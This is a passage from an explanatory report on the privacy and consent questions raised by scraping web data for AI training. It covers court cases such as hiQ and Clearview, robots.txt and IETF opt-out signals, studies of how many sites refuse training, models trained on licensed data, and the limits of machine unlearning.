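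In an earlier dispute, courts considered the privacy of LinkedIn members who were not parties to the case. A company called hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers a tool that predicted which employees were likely to leave. LinkedIn tried to block the scraping, pointing out that some 50 million members had chosen a setting that stopped the site from announcing changes to their profiles. In 2019, and again in 2022, a federal appeals court sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage. It doubted that members expected privacy in what they had posted publicly, and thought that scraping open pages probably did not violate the federal law against hacking. LinkedIn eventually won a $500,000 judgment for breach of its terms of use.

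### Clearview AI

Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs to build a face search engine for the police, and it has faced more legal trouble than any other scraper of public pictures. Since 2008, Illinois law has required companies to get written permission before they measure someone's face, even if the photograph is public. People can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

In 2022 Clearview settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union. It agreed not to give most private companies in the United States access to its database, and not to sell to the police in Illinois for five years. In a separate class action, damages of $1,000 for each of Illinois's roughly 12.5 million residents would have come to $12.5 billion if Clearview had measured all their faces. The settlement of that case valued the whole company at about $225 million.

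Because Clearview could not pay such a sum, the plaintiffs accepted the value of a 23 percent stake in the company, roughly $52 million. A federal judge in Chicago approved the deal in March 2025, over objections from many state attorneys general that it did not stop the company's practices. Oddly, the people whose photos Clearview collected without asking will get more money if its business does well.

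European regulators reached clearer conclusions but had less effect. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million in 2024, for a total of 90.5 million. The regulators found that the company had no legal basis for collecting the pictures, and that measuring faces to identify people fell under the ban on processing sensitive data. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, has disputed the regulators' authority and apparently paid none of the fines. A British tribunal overturned a fine of £7.5 million on jurisdictional grounds in 2023, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025 and sent the case back.

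The Illinois law is far narrower than the GDPR, yet it restricted Clearview more, partly because the company had customers and assets within reach of American courts. The GDPR is more likely to restrict companies such as Meta and OpenAI, which have European offices and millions of European users.

### The argument of "The Great Scrape"

In *The Great Scrape*, law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping personal data violates nearly every principle on which privacy laws rest. The designer's résumé is an example. Nobody told her about the copying or asked for her consent. Common Crawl stored her page for any future use, although privacy principles call for data to be collected for a specific purpose. It also kept the whole page rather than collecting as little as possible. She has no practical way to see, correct or delete the copies, and nobody checks what people do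 with them after downloading them.

Solove and Hartzog reject the argument that anyone may take public data. American courts have found privacy interests in a car's movements on public roads, and in scattered public records that are hard to find until someone compiles them. Scraping similarly makes it easy to collect data that once took a person weeks to copy by hand. They also criticize scraped websites, because a site's privacy promises mean little if it lets any bot take its users' data. They would treat weak defences against scraping as a failure of data security.

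One objection is that search engines do the same things. Google also copies whole pages without asking the people who appear on them, keeps the copies, and lets users search them for any purpose. If scraping violates privacy principles, a strict reading of those principles would also outlaw web search, the Internet Archive and much journalism. Solove and Hartzog concede the point, writing that "a world without scraping would hobble the internet." They want the law to require a legitimate basis for scraping, encourage scraping in the public interest, and restrict harmful or risky uses.

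Their proposal has the same weakness as contextual integrity, because someone has to decide what the public interest is, and companies will argue that it includes their products. It is still more workable than a choice between banning all reuse and allowing all of it. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google was responsible under data protection law for the personal data in its search results, and that people could ask it to remove links from searches for their names. Web search continued after the ruling, which shows that a law can cover public data without making every use of it unlawful.

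A search engine can remove a link within days of a request, but a request made after a model is trained may have little effect on what the model has learned. So the search engine precedent supports training without consent only if developers let people refuse before training or can make a later refusal effective.

### What counts as consent, and who relies on it

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, given through a clear action. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that a box ticked in advance by a website doesn't count. People must also be able to withdraw their consent as easily as they gave it. California's definition is similar, and explicitly excludes accepting general terms of use. India also requires consent to be unconditional and limited to the data necessary for the stated purpose. The photographer who accepted a site's terms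 in 2012 would not have given valid consent to AI training under any of these definitions.

Developers seldom rely on consent for scraped data. KIberblick notes that AI companies often base their training on legitimate interests, and Meta did so even for its own users, whom it could have asked. An opt-in request would probably have left Meta with only a small part of the material, since few of the German users in noyb's survey wanted Meta to train on their data. Consent also creates a continuing obligation, because anyone who withdraws it can ask for their data to be removed from the dataset. California's privacy law requires consent in only a few situations and does not cover public information.

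India's Act relies on consent more heavily than the other two, but it exempts much of what developers scrape. To train on data that isn't exempt, such as the manager's phone number, a company would have to find him and ask, which would cost far more than the number is worth to it. The sensible way to comply is to delete the number before training, so a strict consent rule would protect him without anyone asking for his consent.

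## Whether a refusal can be expressed and obeyed

The case for training without asking people is much stronger if they can refuse. European copyright law lets companies mine a work until its owner objects, and the Cologne court counted Meta's objection form in the company's favour. Meta could offer a form because it knew who its users were. On the open web, people refuse mainly through robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should leave alone. *Who sets the consent signal?*, which covers 3.4 million sites in five European countries, reports that more than 93 percent of the opt-outs in each country were in this file.

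### How robots.txt works

Site operators have used robots.txt since 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022. Suppose the image-sharing site that hosts the stranger's copy of the designer's résumé publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
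Disallow: /
```

A well-behaved crawler requests this file first and looks for the group of rules under its own name. The file closes the whole site to GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, but closes only the drafts to Googlebot. Because Googlebot has its own group, it skips the general rules under the asterisk and may fetch the private folder, which the operator probably did not intend. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, has no group here, so it follows the general rules and may copy everything outside the private folder. If a site has no robots.txt, crawlers may fetch everything.

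Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* that these rules are requests. According to the standard itself, they "are not a form of access authorization."

The site's operator writes the file, and the people who post there have no say in it. Even people with their own sites often cannot edit it, as the study of artists' websites found. The rules also apply to an address rather than a picture, so if the designer had closed her portfolio site to every crawler in 2016, the stranger's copy on the other site would still have been open to them.

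A new robots.txt rule affects only later visits by crawlers. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for refusals in CommonPool, whose links all come from Common Crawl. Among pictures from the 50 domains that supplied the most, they could read the robots.txt rules for about 1.13 million. For 28 percent of these, the host had barred Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, from its whole site. Common Crawl obeys such rules, so these hosts probably added them after the links were collected.

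Lee and colleagues suspect that the hosts added the rule after Common Crawl's visit. Or Common Crawl may never have visited those hosts, because web pages often display pictures from a different server, and the crawler needed to read only the page to record a picture's address. Either way, the rule had no effect on people who later downloaded the pictures with CommonPool's script, because the script doesn't identify itself as CCBot.

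Operators also have to refuse crawlers by name, and a crawler's name doesn't always reveal its purpose. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user asks for it. Anthropic has a similar set. An operator who knows all these names can refuse training and still appear in search results. But CCBot collects pages for both historians and AI developers, so an operator has to accept or refuse both.

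Many site operators overlook CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Among the European sites that refused AI crawlers by name, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18 percent in Hungary to 53 percent in Poland. The others refused particular companies' crawlers but let Common Crawl copy their pages for anyone to use, including those companies.

### A vocabulary for preferences

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to let sites say how others may use their content after fetching it. In the August 2026 version of the group's draft vocabulary, number 07, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define two categories of use:

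- Model training, which has the label `train-ai`, means using content to change the parameters of an AI model that generates synthetic content.
- Search, which has the label `search`, means using content in an application that mainly selects pages and directs people to them. Results must link to the original, and excerpts may only help people judge whether it is relevant. AI-written summaries do not count as search.

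An operator can answer yes or no to each. A server that sends someone the résumé could include the answers in its header, the technical information that precedes a file:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: image/jpeg
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

A companion draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), defines this header and an equivalent line for robots.txt. The header applies to a single file, so a site could let each user choose. The designer's picture could carry a refusal while her neighbour's did not. Neither method is retroactive. A crawler follows the preference in place when it fetches a file, and a later change applies only once it has fetched the file again.

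When two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. If the designer could attach a refusal to her picture, a host could not cancel it by allowing training unless an agreement she had made cancelled it. If nobody has stated a preference, the result is "unknown," and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should then do. They also leave developers to decide whether to follow a preference at all.

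The definition of training is narrow enough that a refusal would not cover a tool that ranks job applicants or a face search engine, because neither generates content. It might also not cover CLIP, which only matches pictures with captions. A site that refuses training but allows search still lets search companies train models on its pages, as long as they use those models only for search.

The group has struggled to agree. When it asked members to approve the drafts in September 2025, several raised fundamental objections. The most important, according to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use AI at nearly every step, so a site operator who refused "AI" might accidentally disappear from search results. The chairs then asked to extend the deadline by a year, to August 2026, according to their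 IETF slides.

A replacement proposal included a category for content that AI systems present to their users. According to an AI-generated summary of the March 2026 meeting, IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), this proposal had also failed by then, and the chairs removed the disputed terms to reach agreement on a minimal version. The draft on attaching preferences lapsed in the meantime, because IETF drafts expire after six months. IETF's list of the group's documents, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, shows version 04 as expired, but Illyes and Thomson revived the draft in August as version 05.

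Version 07 of the vocabulary carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus, and Keller and Thomson replaced it with version 08 in September. By November the group had nearly settled its definition of training and provisionally agreed on one for search, according to Alissa Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026). Members were still arguing about AI answers, which AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide to the drafts, lists as a third use beside training and search. The group has therefore also missed its second deadline.

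### One refusal for four companies

On 30 October 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would support a simpler signal, proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley. Site operators would write an ordinary group of robots.txt rules but put the name of a purpose, such as AI training, where a crawler's name would go. They would no longer need to keep up with a growing list of crawlers, and existing crawlers can already read the format.

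The proposal has no official standing at the IETF. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, thinks it could become the standard anyway, because all four companies have promised to support it by 2027. She criticizes it for having no matching signal for search, although Google and Microsoft run almost the entire search market and could easily have offered one.

The same line will have different effects at different companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply it to grounding, the use of web pages to support Gemini's answers. Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as a refusal in March 2027, so sites that rely on them will lose their opt-out unless they switch. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Abu-Fadel (2026)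 points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers still depend on each company to keep its word.

### Licences, registries and metadata

Other mechanisms let people attach conditions to their work or make a refusal apply to a work on any site where it appears. *AI.TXT*, a draft proposal, describes a file in which a site operator can list licence terms and required credits as well as preferences. Really Simple Licensing, a protocol that Reddit, Yahoo and others backed in 2025, also lets the operator state a price. An opt-out registry is a database in which people list works they don't want developers to train on. Metadata is information stored in a work's own file, such as the copyright field that many cameras can fill in.

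| | Licensing protocol | Opt-out registry | Metadata in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The site's operator | Anyone who knows about the registry | Whoever makes or edits the file |
| Does it cover copies elsewhere? | No | Yes, if the developer can match the copy to the entry | Yes, unless someone removes the metadata or takes a screenshot |
| Main weakness | Developers can ignore the offer | People have to list their works one by one | Each format needs its own method, and plain text has none |

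Metadata would have helped the designer most if the stranger had saved her original file, though many sites delete metadata from uploaded pictures. Her former manager could use only a registry that accepted phone numbers, as the US Do Not Call Registry for telemarketing does. Like other opt-outs, registries help only people who know that companies train on their work.

### How many sites refuse

Estimates of how many sites refuse AI training depend heavily on which sites researchers count. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues examined the domains that supplied three collections of training text, comparing the 2,000 that supplied the most text with a random sample of the rest. *Who sets the consent signal?* covers nearly every reachable site among the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded, plus a random sample from the register of all Slovak domains.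 Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, sampled start-ups' websites.

| Study | Sites counted | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues (2024) | The 2,000 domains that supplied the most text | 26.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues (2024) | A random sample of domains in the same collections | 3.4% |
| *Who sets the consent signal?* | 3,445,751 sites in five countries | 1.3% |
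| *Who sets the consent signal?* | 7,787 sites from the Slovak register | 4.3% |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 start-up sites | 3.2% |

The highest and lowest figures are compatible because a small share of sites can hold a large share of the text. Popular sites opt out much more often than others. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31 percent opt out, compared with 0.7 percent of German sites overall. The Slovak register shows that lists based on Common Crawl miss about a third of the country's opt-outs, because sites that block CCBot seldom appear in them.

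### Refusals in CommonPool

Most audits look only at robots.txt, but people also express refusals in captions, watermarks and terms of service. Lee and colleagues took 47.7 million pictures with English captions from a version of CommonPool containing one percent of the dataset, and used software to look for copyright notices in the captions, in text inside the pictures and in the files' metadata. They found notices in 1.22 million cases, or 2.6 percent, which implies about 122 million in the full dataset.

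Almost nine in ten of these notices were in the metadata, where someone looking at the picture would not see them. A copyright notice is also weaker than a refusal of AI training. The person who wrote it claimed ownership, perhaps years before image generators existed, and may have had no view on training.

The team then read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most pictures. These domains accounted for about 45 percent of the English-language sample, and 60 percent of their pictures came from domains whose terms forbid scraping. Only 3 percent came from domains whose terms also mention AI.

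The 60 percent figure is a rough guide to what people wanted, because CommonPool lists the address of each picture but not of the page on which it appeared. Over a quarter of the pictures from the top 50 domains came from networks that store and deliver files for other websites. Amazon's terms for its storage service, for example, do not show what a photographer who keeps her pictures there would allow. Lee and colleagues recommend that curators publish the page addresses too, which would let people check the terms of the site where each picture appeared.

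Watermarks are a clearer sign that an owner objects to copying. The team looked at 955 random pictures and found 106 with watermarks, which suggests that 9 to 13 percent of CommonPool has them. But software could not find them reliably. In a standard test, one detector caught 96 percent of the watermarked pictures, and 97 percent of the pictures it flagged had watermarks. On CommonPool, those figures fell to 52 and 43 percent, largely because detectors mistake ordinary text in a picture for a watermark.

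Another detector caught 75 percent of the watermarks in CommonPool, but only 11 percent of the pictures it flagged had one. The watermark scores that LAION published with LAION-5B caught 51 percent of the watermarks, and about a third of the pictures they flagged had a watermark. These tests date from 2025, and stronger image models may now do better, but a developer who relied on the scores when LAION-5B came out would have missed about half the watermarks.

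### Whether crawlers obey

The most direct evidence comes from *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), a controlled study by Kim and colleagues that Mehri and colleagues cite. Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt rules on servers they controlled and recorded how self-identified crawlers responded. Compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers were therefore least likely to obey when site operators told them to stay away, the instruction that matters most for refusing AI training.

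Common Crawl appears to do better. In the Slovak sample, 2.75 percent of the sites missing from its records blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35 percent of the sites in them. We would expect this if the crawler obeys, since it would seldom record a site that blocked it. Some of the 0.35 percent may have added the block after they were recorded.

Studies of crawlers that identify themselves cannot show how many others use a false name or none. A developer can also follow the rules literally and still disregard what a site's operator wanted. Among the CommonPool pictures whose hosts mentioned GPTBot, 93 percent were on sites closed entirely to it. Among the pictures whose hosts had general rules for unnamed crawlers, only 4 percent were on sites that those rules closed entirely. CommonPool's download tool was anonymous, so if it had checked robots.txt, it would still have found most of the pictures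 open, even on sites that had refused every AI company by name.

Website operators can block a crawler by refusing to send it pages, rather than only asking it to stay away. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, has asked owners of new sites whether to block AI crawlers. Blocking works against any crawler Cloudflare can recognize, even if its developer ignores robots.txt.

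Terms of service, like other contracts, generally bind only those who accept them, and a crawler that reads public pages without an account may never have done so. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. LinkedIn won its claim against hiQ for breach of terms, but it had to sue, which the designer could hardly do. European copyright law lets sites opt out of commercial data mining in their terms, but less than 0.1 percent of sites in each of the five countries had such an opt-out. Terms also protect the site more than its users. Reddit, for example, can forbid others to scrape its pages and still sell access to them.

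### Defaults and silence

Many opt-outs come from platforms' default settings. Between mid-August and mid-September 2026, Shoptet, which runs online shops for merchants in the Czech Republic and neighbouring countries, seems to have added a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allowed search and refused AI training. Merchants can change the setting, but 60 percent of the Czech shops had the line in October. This default accounted for 78 percent of all opt-outs on the Czech list. Without it, 0.84 percent of Czech sites would have opted out instead of 3.82 percent.

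IdoSell, a Polish competitor, also refuses AI crawlers by default, and 95 percent of its 2,558 shops refused them. Cloudflare and the website builder Squarespace offer settings that customers have to switch on, and no more than 2.1 percent of their sites used them in any of the five countries. Probably few of IdoSell's or Squarespace's customers made a deliberate choice, since otherwise Polish shopkeepers would object to AI crawlers almost unanimously and Squarespace's customers hardly at all.

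A developer might therefore argue that it can ignore a refusal that came from a platform's default. Advertisers made this argument about Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track people across the web. When Microsoft turned it on by default in 2012, they objected that it no longer expressed a user's choice, and most ignored it. European courts have not settled whether a default counts as the copyright owner's own reservation of rights.

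If a default refusal does not count because nobody chose it, the same is true of a default permission, and most sites that allow training have never mentioned it. Developers should obey default refusals because a developer that wrongly leaves out a merchant's page can ask for it later, but it may be unable to undo training on a page whose owner would have refused. Platforms should tell customers which settings were chosen on their behalf. A sign-up question like Cloudflare's is better evidence of what an owner wants than any default.

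Silence can amount to consent among people who understand each other. If someone tells a meeting that she will record it unless anyone objects, and waits for an answer, the people who say nothing have agreed. They know what she plans to do, they can easily object, and everyone understands what silence means. None of this is true of the designer, who does not know that a stranger copied her résumé, or of her manager, who knows even less.

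Search engines have always treated silence as permission, as defenders of open reuse can point out, but site owners have had about thirty years to learn what search engines do, and they get visitors in return. An owner who leaves a site open has therefore given fairly good evidence of accepting search, though not of accepting a use that became common much later. A large news publisher, by contrast, probably knows about AI training and has staff who can edit robots.txt. By the end of 2023, 48 percent of the leading news sites in ten countries had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, so it is reasonable to infer that some of those that didn't had decided to allow them. That inference would be unreasonable for someone who once answered a question about a boiler on a forum. Developers may have other grounds for training on her reply, such as the argument that publishing something lets others learn from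 it, but they can't claim that she agreed.

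## Whether developers can do without the data or remove it later

Developers can't contact everyone behind billions of web pages, so those who train without asking often say that getting permission is impracticable. But they could still leave the material out, and whether that is practicable depends on how much worse the model would be. Researchers have estimated this by training similar models with and without the data. Developers could also offer to remove people's data after training, which would matter to those who learn about it only afterward, as most people do.

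### Models trained on openly licensed text

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used only text that was in the public domain, such as old books, or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. In late 2024 they gathered about eight terabytes from 30 sources, including patents, court opinions, research papers, software, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. Cleaning cut this to 1.8 terabytes. Only 58 gigabytes of that came from Common Crawl web pages, although the team had searched 52 snapshots for Creative Commons notices. Many notices covered only one picture on a page, so the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand.

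They then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, and compared them with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. To reach a trillion tokens, they had to repeat many of their sources six times. In the table, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and MMLU uses exam questions in academic and professional subjects.

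| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 62.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 76.2 | 34.8 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 64.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 76.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 |

Comma's lead over Llama 1 comes from two programming tests. Without them, Llama 1 is ahead by about a point. Comma does worst on a test about everyday scenes, and Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that scores on that test depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. Much of that is incidental public data, so leaving it out seems to reduce a model's knowledge of ordinary life.

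Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba released in 2025, is well ahead of both Comma models, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much further ahead. Licensing explains only part of the gap, since Qwen3 trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens. But the Comma models trained on fewer tokens partly because less openly licensed text is available. The cleaned collection holds roughly 460 billion tokens, so a developer would have to repeat it almost 80 times to match Qwen3's 36 trillion. The supply is growing, and about half of the collection dates from 2020 or later.

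### Whether an open licence is consent to training

An open licence is a form of permission that is broader than most. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose one may never have thought about language models, but they point out that many licences cover formats "now known or hereafter devised." On this reading, the author resembles a blood donor who knowingly agrees to unspecified future studies.

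The comparison fits some authors better than others. A programmer chooses the licence for her own code, but someone who answers a question on Stack Exchange has to accept the site's licence to post, much as the photographer accepted her site's terms in 2012. People who release their work for reuse may still object to training on it, as the Unsplash case suggested.

People also disagree about whether share-alike conditions like Wikipedia's, which apply to adaptations of a work, extend to models trained on it. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), about a Dutch training collection, leaves out share-alike text on the assumption that a model is a derivative work. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), about a Tamil model, takes the opposite position on training data in general but says this is "not a settled legal question." The Common Pile includes share-alike text. Most open licences also require credit, and developers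 cannot yet reliably trace a model's answer to the pages that shaped it.

A licence may also come from someone with no right to grant it. The stranger who reposted the graphic designer's résumé, for example, could have attached a Creative Commons notice to it. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering, and they left out several sources because of it.

### Leaving out sites that refuse

Obeying opt-outs removes much less text. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started with a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages and removed sites whose robots.txt disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the tokens by 8 percent. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained without the disallowed pages averaged 42.8 and the model trained with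 them averaged 42.5, a difference too small to be meaningful. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6.

Medicine was the exception. When the team continued training a model that had already learned from 1.6 trillion tokens, adding back the medical sites that had refused raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on biomedical research questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on public health and science claims. These gains are small, but they might matter to someone who asks a chatbot about a drug.

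Opt-outs reduce model performance so little partly because they didn't remove all the text they were meant to. Other sites republish news articles, so text from *The New York Times* stayed in the collection after the newspaper's own pages were removed. The share of documents with a 50-token match to the newspaper fell only from 0.35 to 0.27 percent. Removing the copies too would probably reduce performance somewhat more.

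Models with 1.5 billion parameters are tiny by current standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger ones. The best evidence at a larger scale comes from Apertus, a family of models from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The first release included models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers checked which sites now block AI crawlers and removed those sites from every crawl since 2013.

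Its successor can also interpret images and sound. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, compare it with other models before the stage of training that turns them into chatbots. On reasoning, mathematics and programming, the larger version averaged 58.3, up from 42.6 for its predecessor. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 82.8 with less than half as many parameters. The two were closer on general language understanding, where Apertus 1.5 scored 69.8 and Qwen3.5 scored 73.3. The strongest proprietary models are further ahead.

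This comparison doesn't show how much opt-outs hurt performance, because Qwen3.5 also differs from Apertus in its training methods and amount of data. Xu and colleagues gave the larger Apertus only half the new training they had planned, to free computers for another project. They also think they trained its predecessor too cautiously. Apertus shows that a public institution can build a useful model at this scale while honoring opt-outs retroactively.

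How much data a developer loses by respecting opt-outs depends heavily on how it treats sites whose wishes it doesn't know. When Xu and colleagues prepared a collection of web pages with pictures, excluding sites known to refuse would have removed about 2 percent of it. Keeping only the sites in their robots.txt database would have removed about 96 percent. The team could not apply opt-outs at all to image collections, such as CommonPool, that omit the address of the page where a picture appeared.

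### What removal after training would require

Suppose the designer writes to a developer that has already trained on her résumé. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), exact unlearning means producing a model that could just as well have come from training without her data. Training involves chance, such as the order of the documents, so the definition compares the range of models each procedure might produce. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference:

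$$\operatorname{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ is a model retrained without the data, $\mathcal{L}$ is the range of models each procedure might produce, and $\tau$ is the acceptable difference.

The sure way to meet the exact standard is to find and remove every copy of the résumé and retrain the model from scratch. To reduce the work, a developer could split its data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. A withdrawal would then require retraining only one model. But each model would learn from only a twentieth of the data, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as too expensive for the largest models.

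Developers train new models regularly, so they could leave withdrawn data out of the next one at almost no extra cost. This removes the data's influence only if the next model is trained from scratch. Apertus 1.5 started from its predecessor's parameters, so pages whose owners refused consent between the two models may still influence it.

Approximate methods instead adjust the existing model. A common one, negative preference optimization, works as follows:

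1. The developer lists the texts to forget and a sample of other texts the model should still handle well, and keeps a copy of the original model.
2. For each text to forget, a program compares the probability $p$ that the current model gives it with the probability $p_0$ that the original gave it, and computes a penalty:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

3. The program changes the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, which makes the text less probable.
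4. It also trains on the other texts in the ordinary way, to limit the damage.
5. The developer stops when the model no longer produces the unwanted text but still does well on everything else.

An older method ran training in reverse and kept pushing $p$ down just as hard until the model wrote nonsense. The penalty above weakens as $p$ falls. With $\beta=0.1$, the push is down to about a quarter of its original strength once $p$ is $e^{20}$ times smaller than $p_0$. For a passage of 50 tokens, that means each token is only about a third less likely on average.

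### How to tell removal from suppression

A model that no longer outputs a phone number may have lost it or may only have learned not to output it. Yoon, Jun and No think the word "unlearning" should apply only when the information is gone. Some popular benchmarks, including one on hazardous knowledge, count wrong answers as success without comparing the model with one that never had the data, so a model that refuses every question would score very well.

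In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built a test in which the right answer was known in advance. He invented 156 people, assigned each a birthplace from a list of 12 cities, and taught two small models the birthplaces of 108 of them. He then made the models forget 48 of those birthplaces. For comparison, he trained models that had never seen those 48, and made others in which he changed only the upper layers, so the facts must still have been in the lower layers.

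Models that still held the facts gave almost the same answers as models that had never learned them. Tests based on those answers scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on the standard measure for telling two groups apart, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Tests of the models' internal states, or of how quickly they relearned, scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

Kaleem then applied these better tests to models that had undergone negative preference optimization, and the results conflicted. A simple classifier could no longer read the birthplaces from the models' internal states, which suggested that the facts were gone. But after he retrained the models on half of the forgotten people, they improved on the other half more than models that had not originally been trained on these people, which suggested that some information remained.

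The unlearned models also overcorrected, giving a person's true birthplace a far lower probability than the untaught models did. A model with no information about someone has no basis for rating her true birthplace less likely than other cities. The overcorrection could itself reveal the secret: if a model gives an unusually low probability to a woman having one particular illness, someone who compares it with other models might guess that she has it.

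These were tiny models with artificial facts, but work on other models supports the same doubt. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which further training brought back more than 88 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, and notes that even unrelated training can undo unlearning. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, argue that testing a model's outputs cannot verify deletion. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, find that reported success depends on which target and recovery test researchers choose. They add that a system with search or memory may retrieve the information from outside the model.

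How much this matters depends on the request. If the designer wants her phone number kept from strangers, suppression plus a filter on the model's output might be enough, as long as the developer never releases the parameters. If she objects to a company benefiting from her work, suppression doesn't address her objection. Even the exact standard requires very little change to the model in her case, because a model trained without her one résumé would probably be almost the same, apart from details like the phone number. The standard requires much more change when ten thousand designers withdraw together, because the model may have learned a skill from their data that it would otherwise lack.

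### Models with removable parts

A developer could also design a model so that contributors can withdraw their data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose contributors each train a separate module on their own computers. The team first trained a shared model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each contributor then takes a copy, freezes the shared part and trains only its own module on its own data. The contributor hands over the module and a short list of numbers describing what kind of text the module is good for. When someone uses the combined model, a router compares each token with these descriptions and sends it to the best-suited modules.

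A contributor can withdraw by having its module and description deleted. No other part of the model was trained on its data, so this removes the data's influence completely without further training. The team simulated seven contributors, including a news archive, a code library and Reddit. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed otherwise.

The full model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the shared part alone. A smaller version with three contributors averaged 47.8, while a conventional model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 using twice as much computing power. Such a model also costs more to run. A later version with two contributors needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model of similar design. *FlexMoRE* (2026) describes smaller modules that reduce this cost.

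A module can still leak its training data. Shi and colleagues chose 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and tried to extract each one by prompting models with its opening. They extracted 1.6 percent from a model trained on that data alone and 0.7 percent from the combined model. A model not trained on the data reproduced 0.1 percent by chance.

Deleting a module protects an organization much better than a person. The designer has no module of her own, and building a model with one for every internet user is not feasible. She could ask the image-sharing site to retrain its module without her résumé, and the retraining would take about a twentieth of the tokens used to train the shared part. But if her résumé was also in the shared part's training data, which came from Common Crawl, retraining the module would not remove the résumé's influence on the shared part.

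Later training makes withdrawal harder. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the shared layers fails when contributors teach a model new skills such as using software tools. It proposes letting each contributor change those layers and then averaging the results. Every contributor then has some influence on the average, so the developer has to keep each contributor's version and recompute the average whenever a contributor leaves.

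### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order a company to delete a whole model, without any need for unlearning. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica covered both the Facebook data and the algorithms derived from it.

The clearest case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition by default for most users while suggesting it was optional, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used some users' pictures to develop face recognition software. In 2021 it agreed to delete any models and algorithms it had built wholly or partly with those pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order over an app that collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission, and paid $1.5 million.

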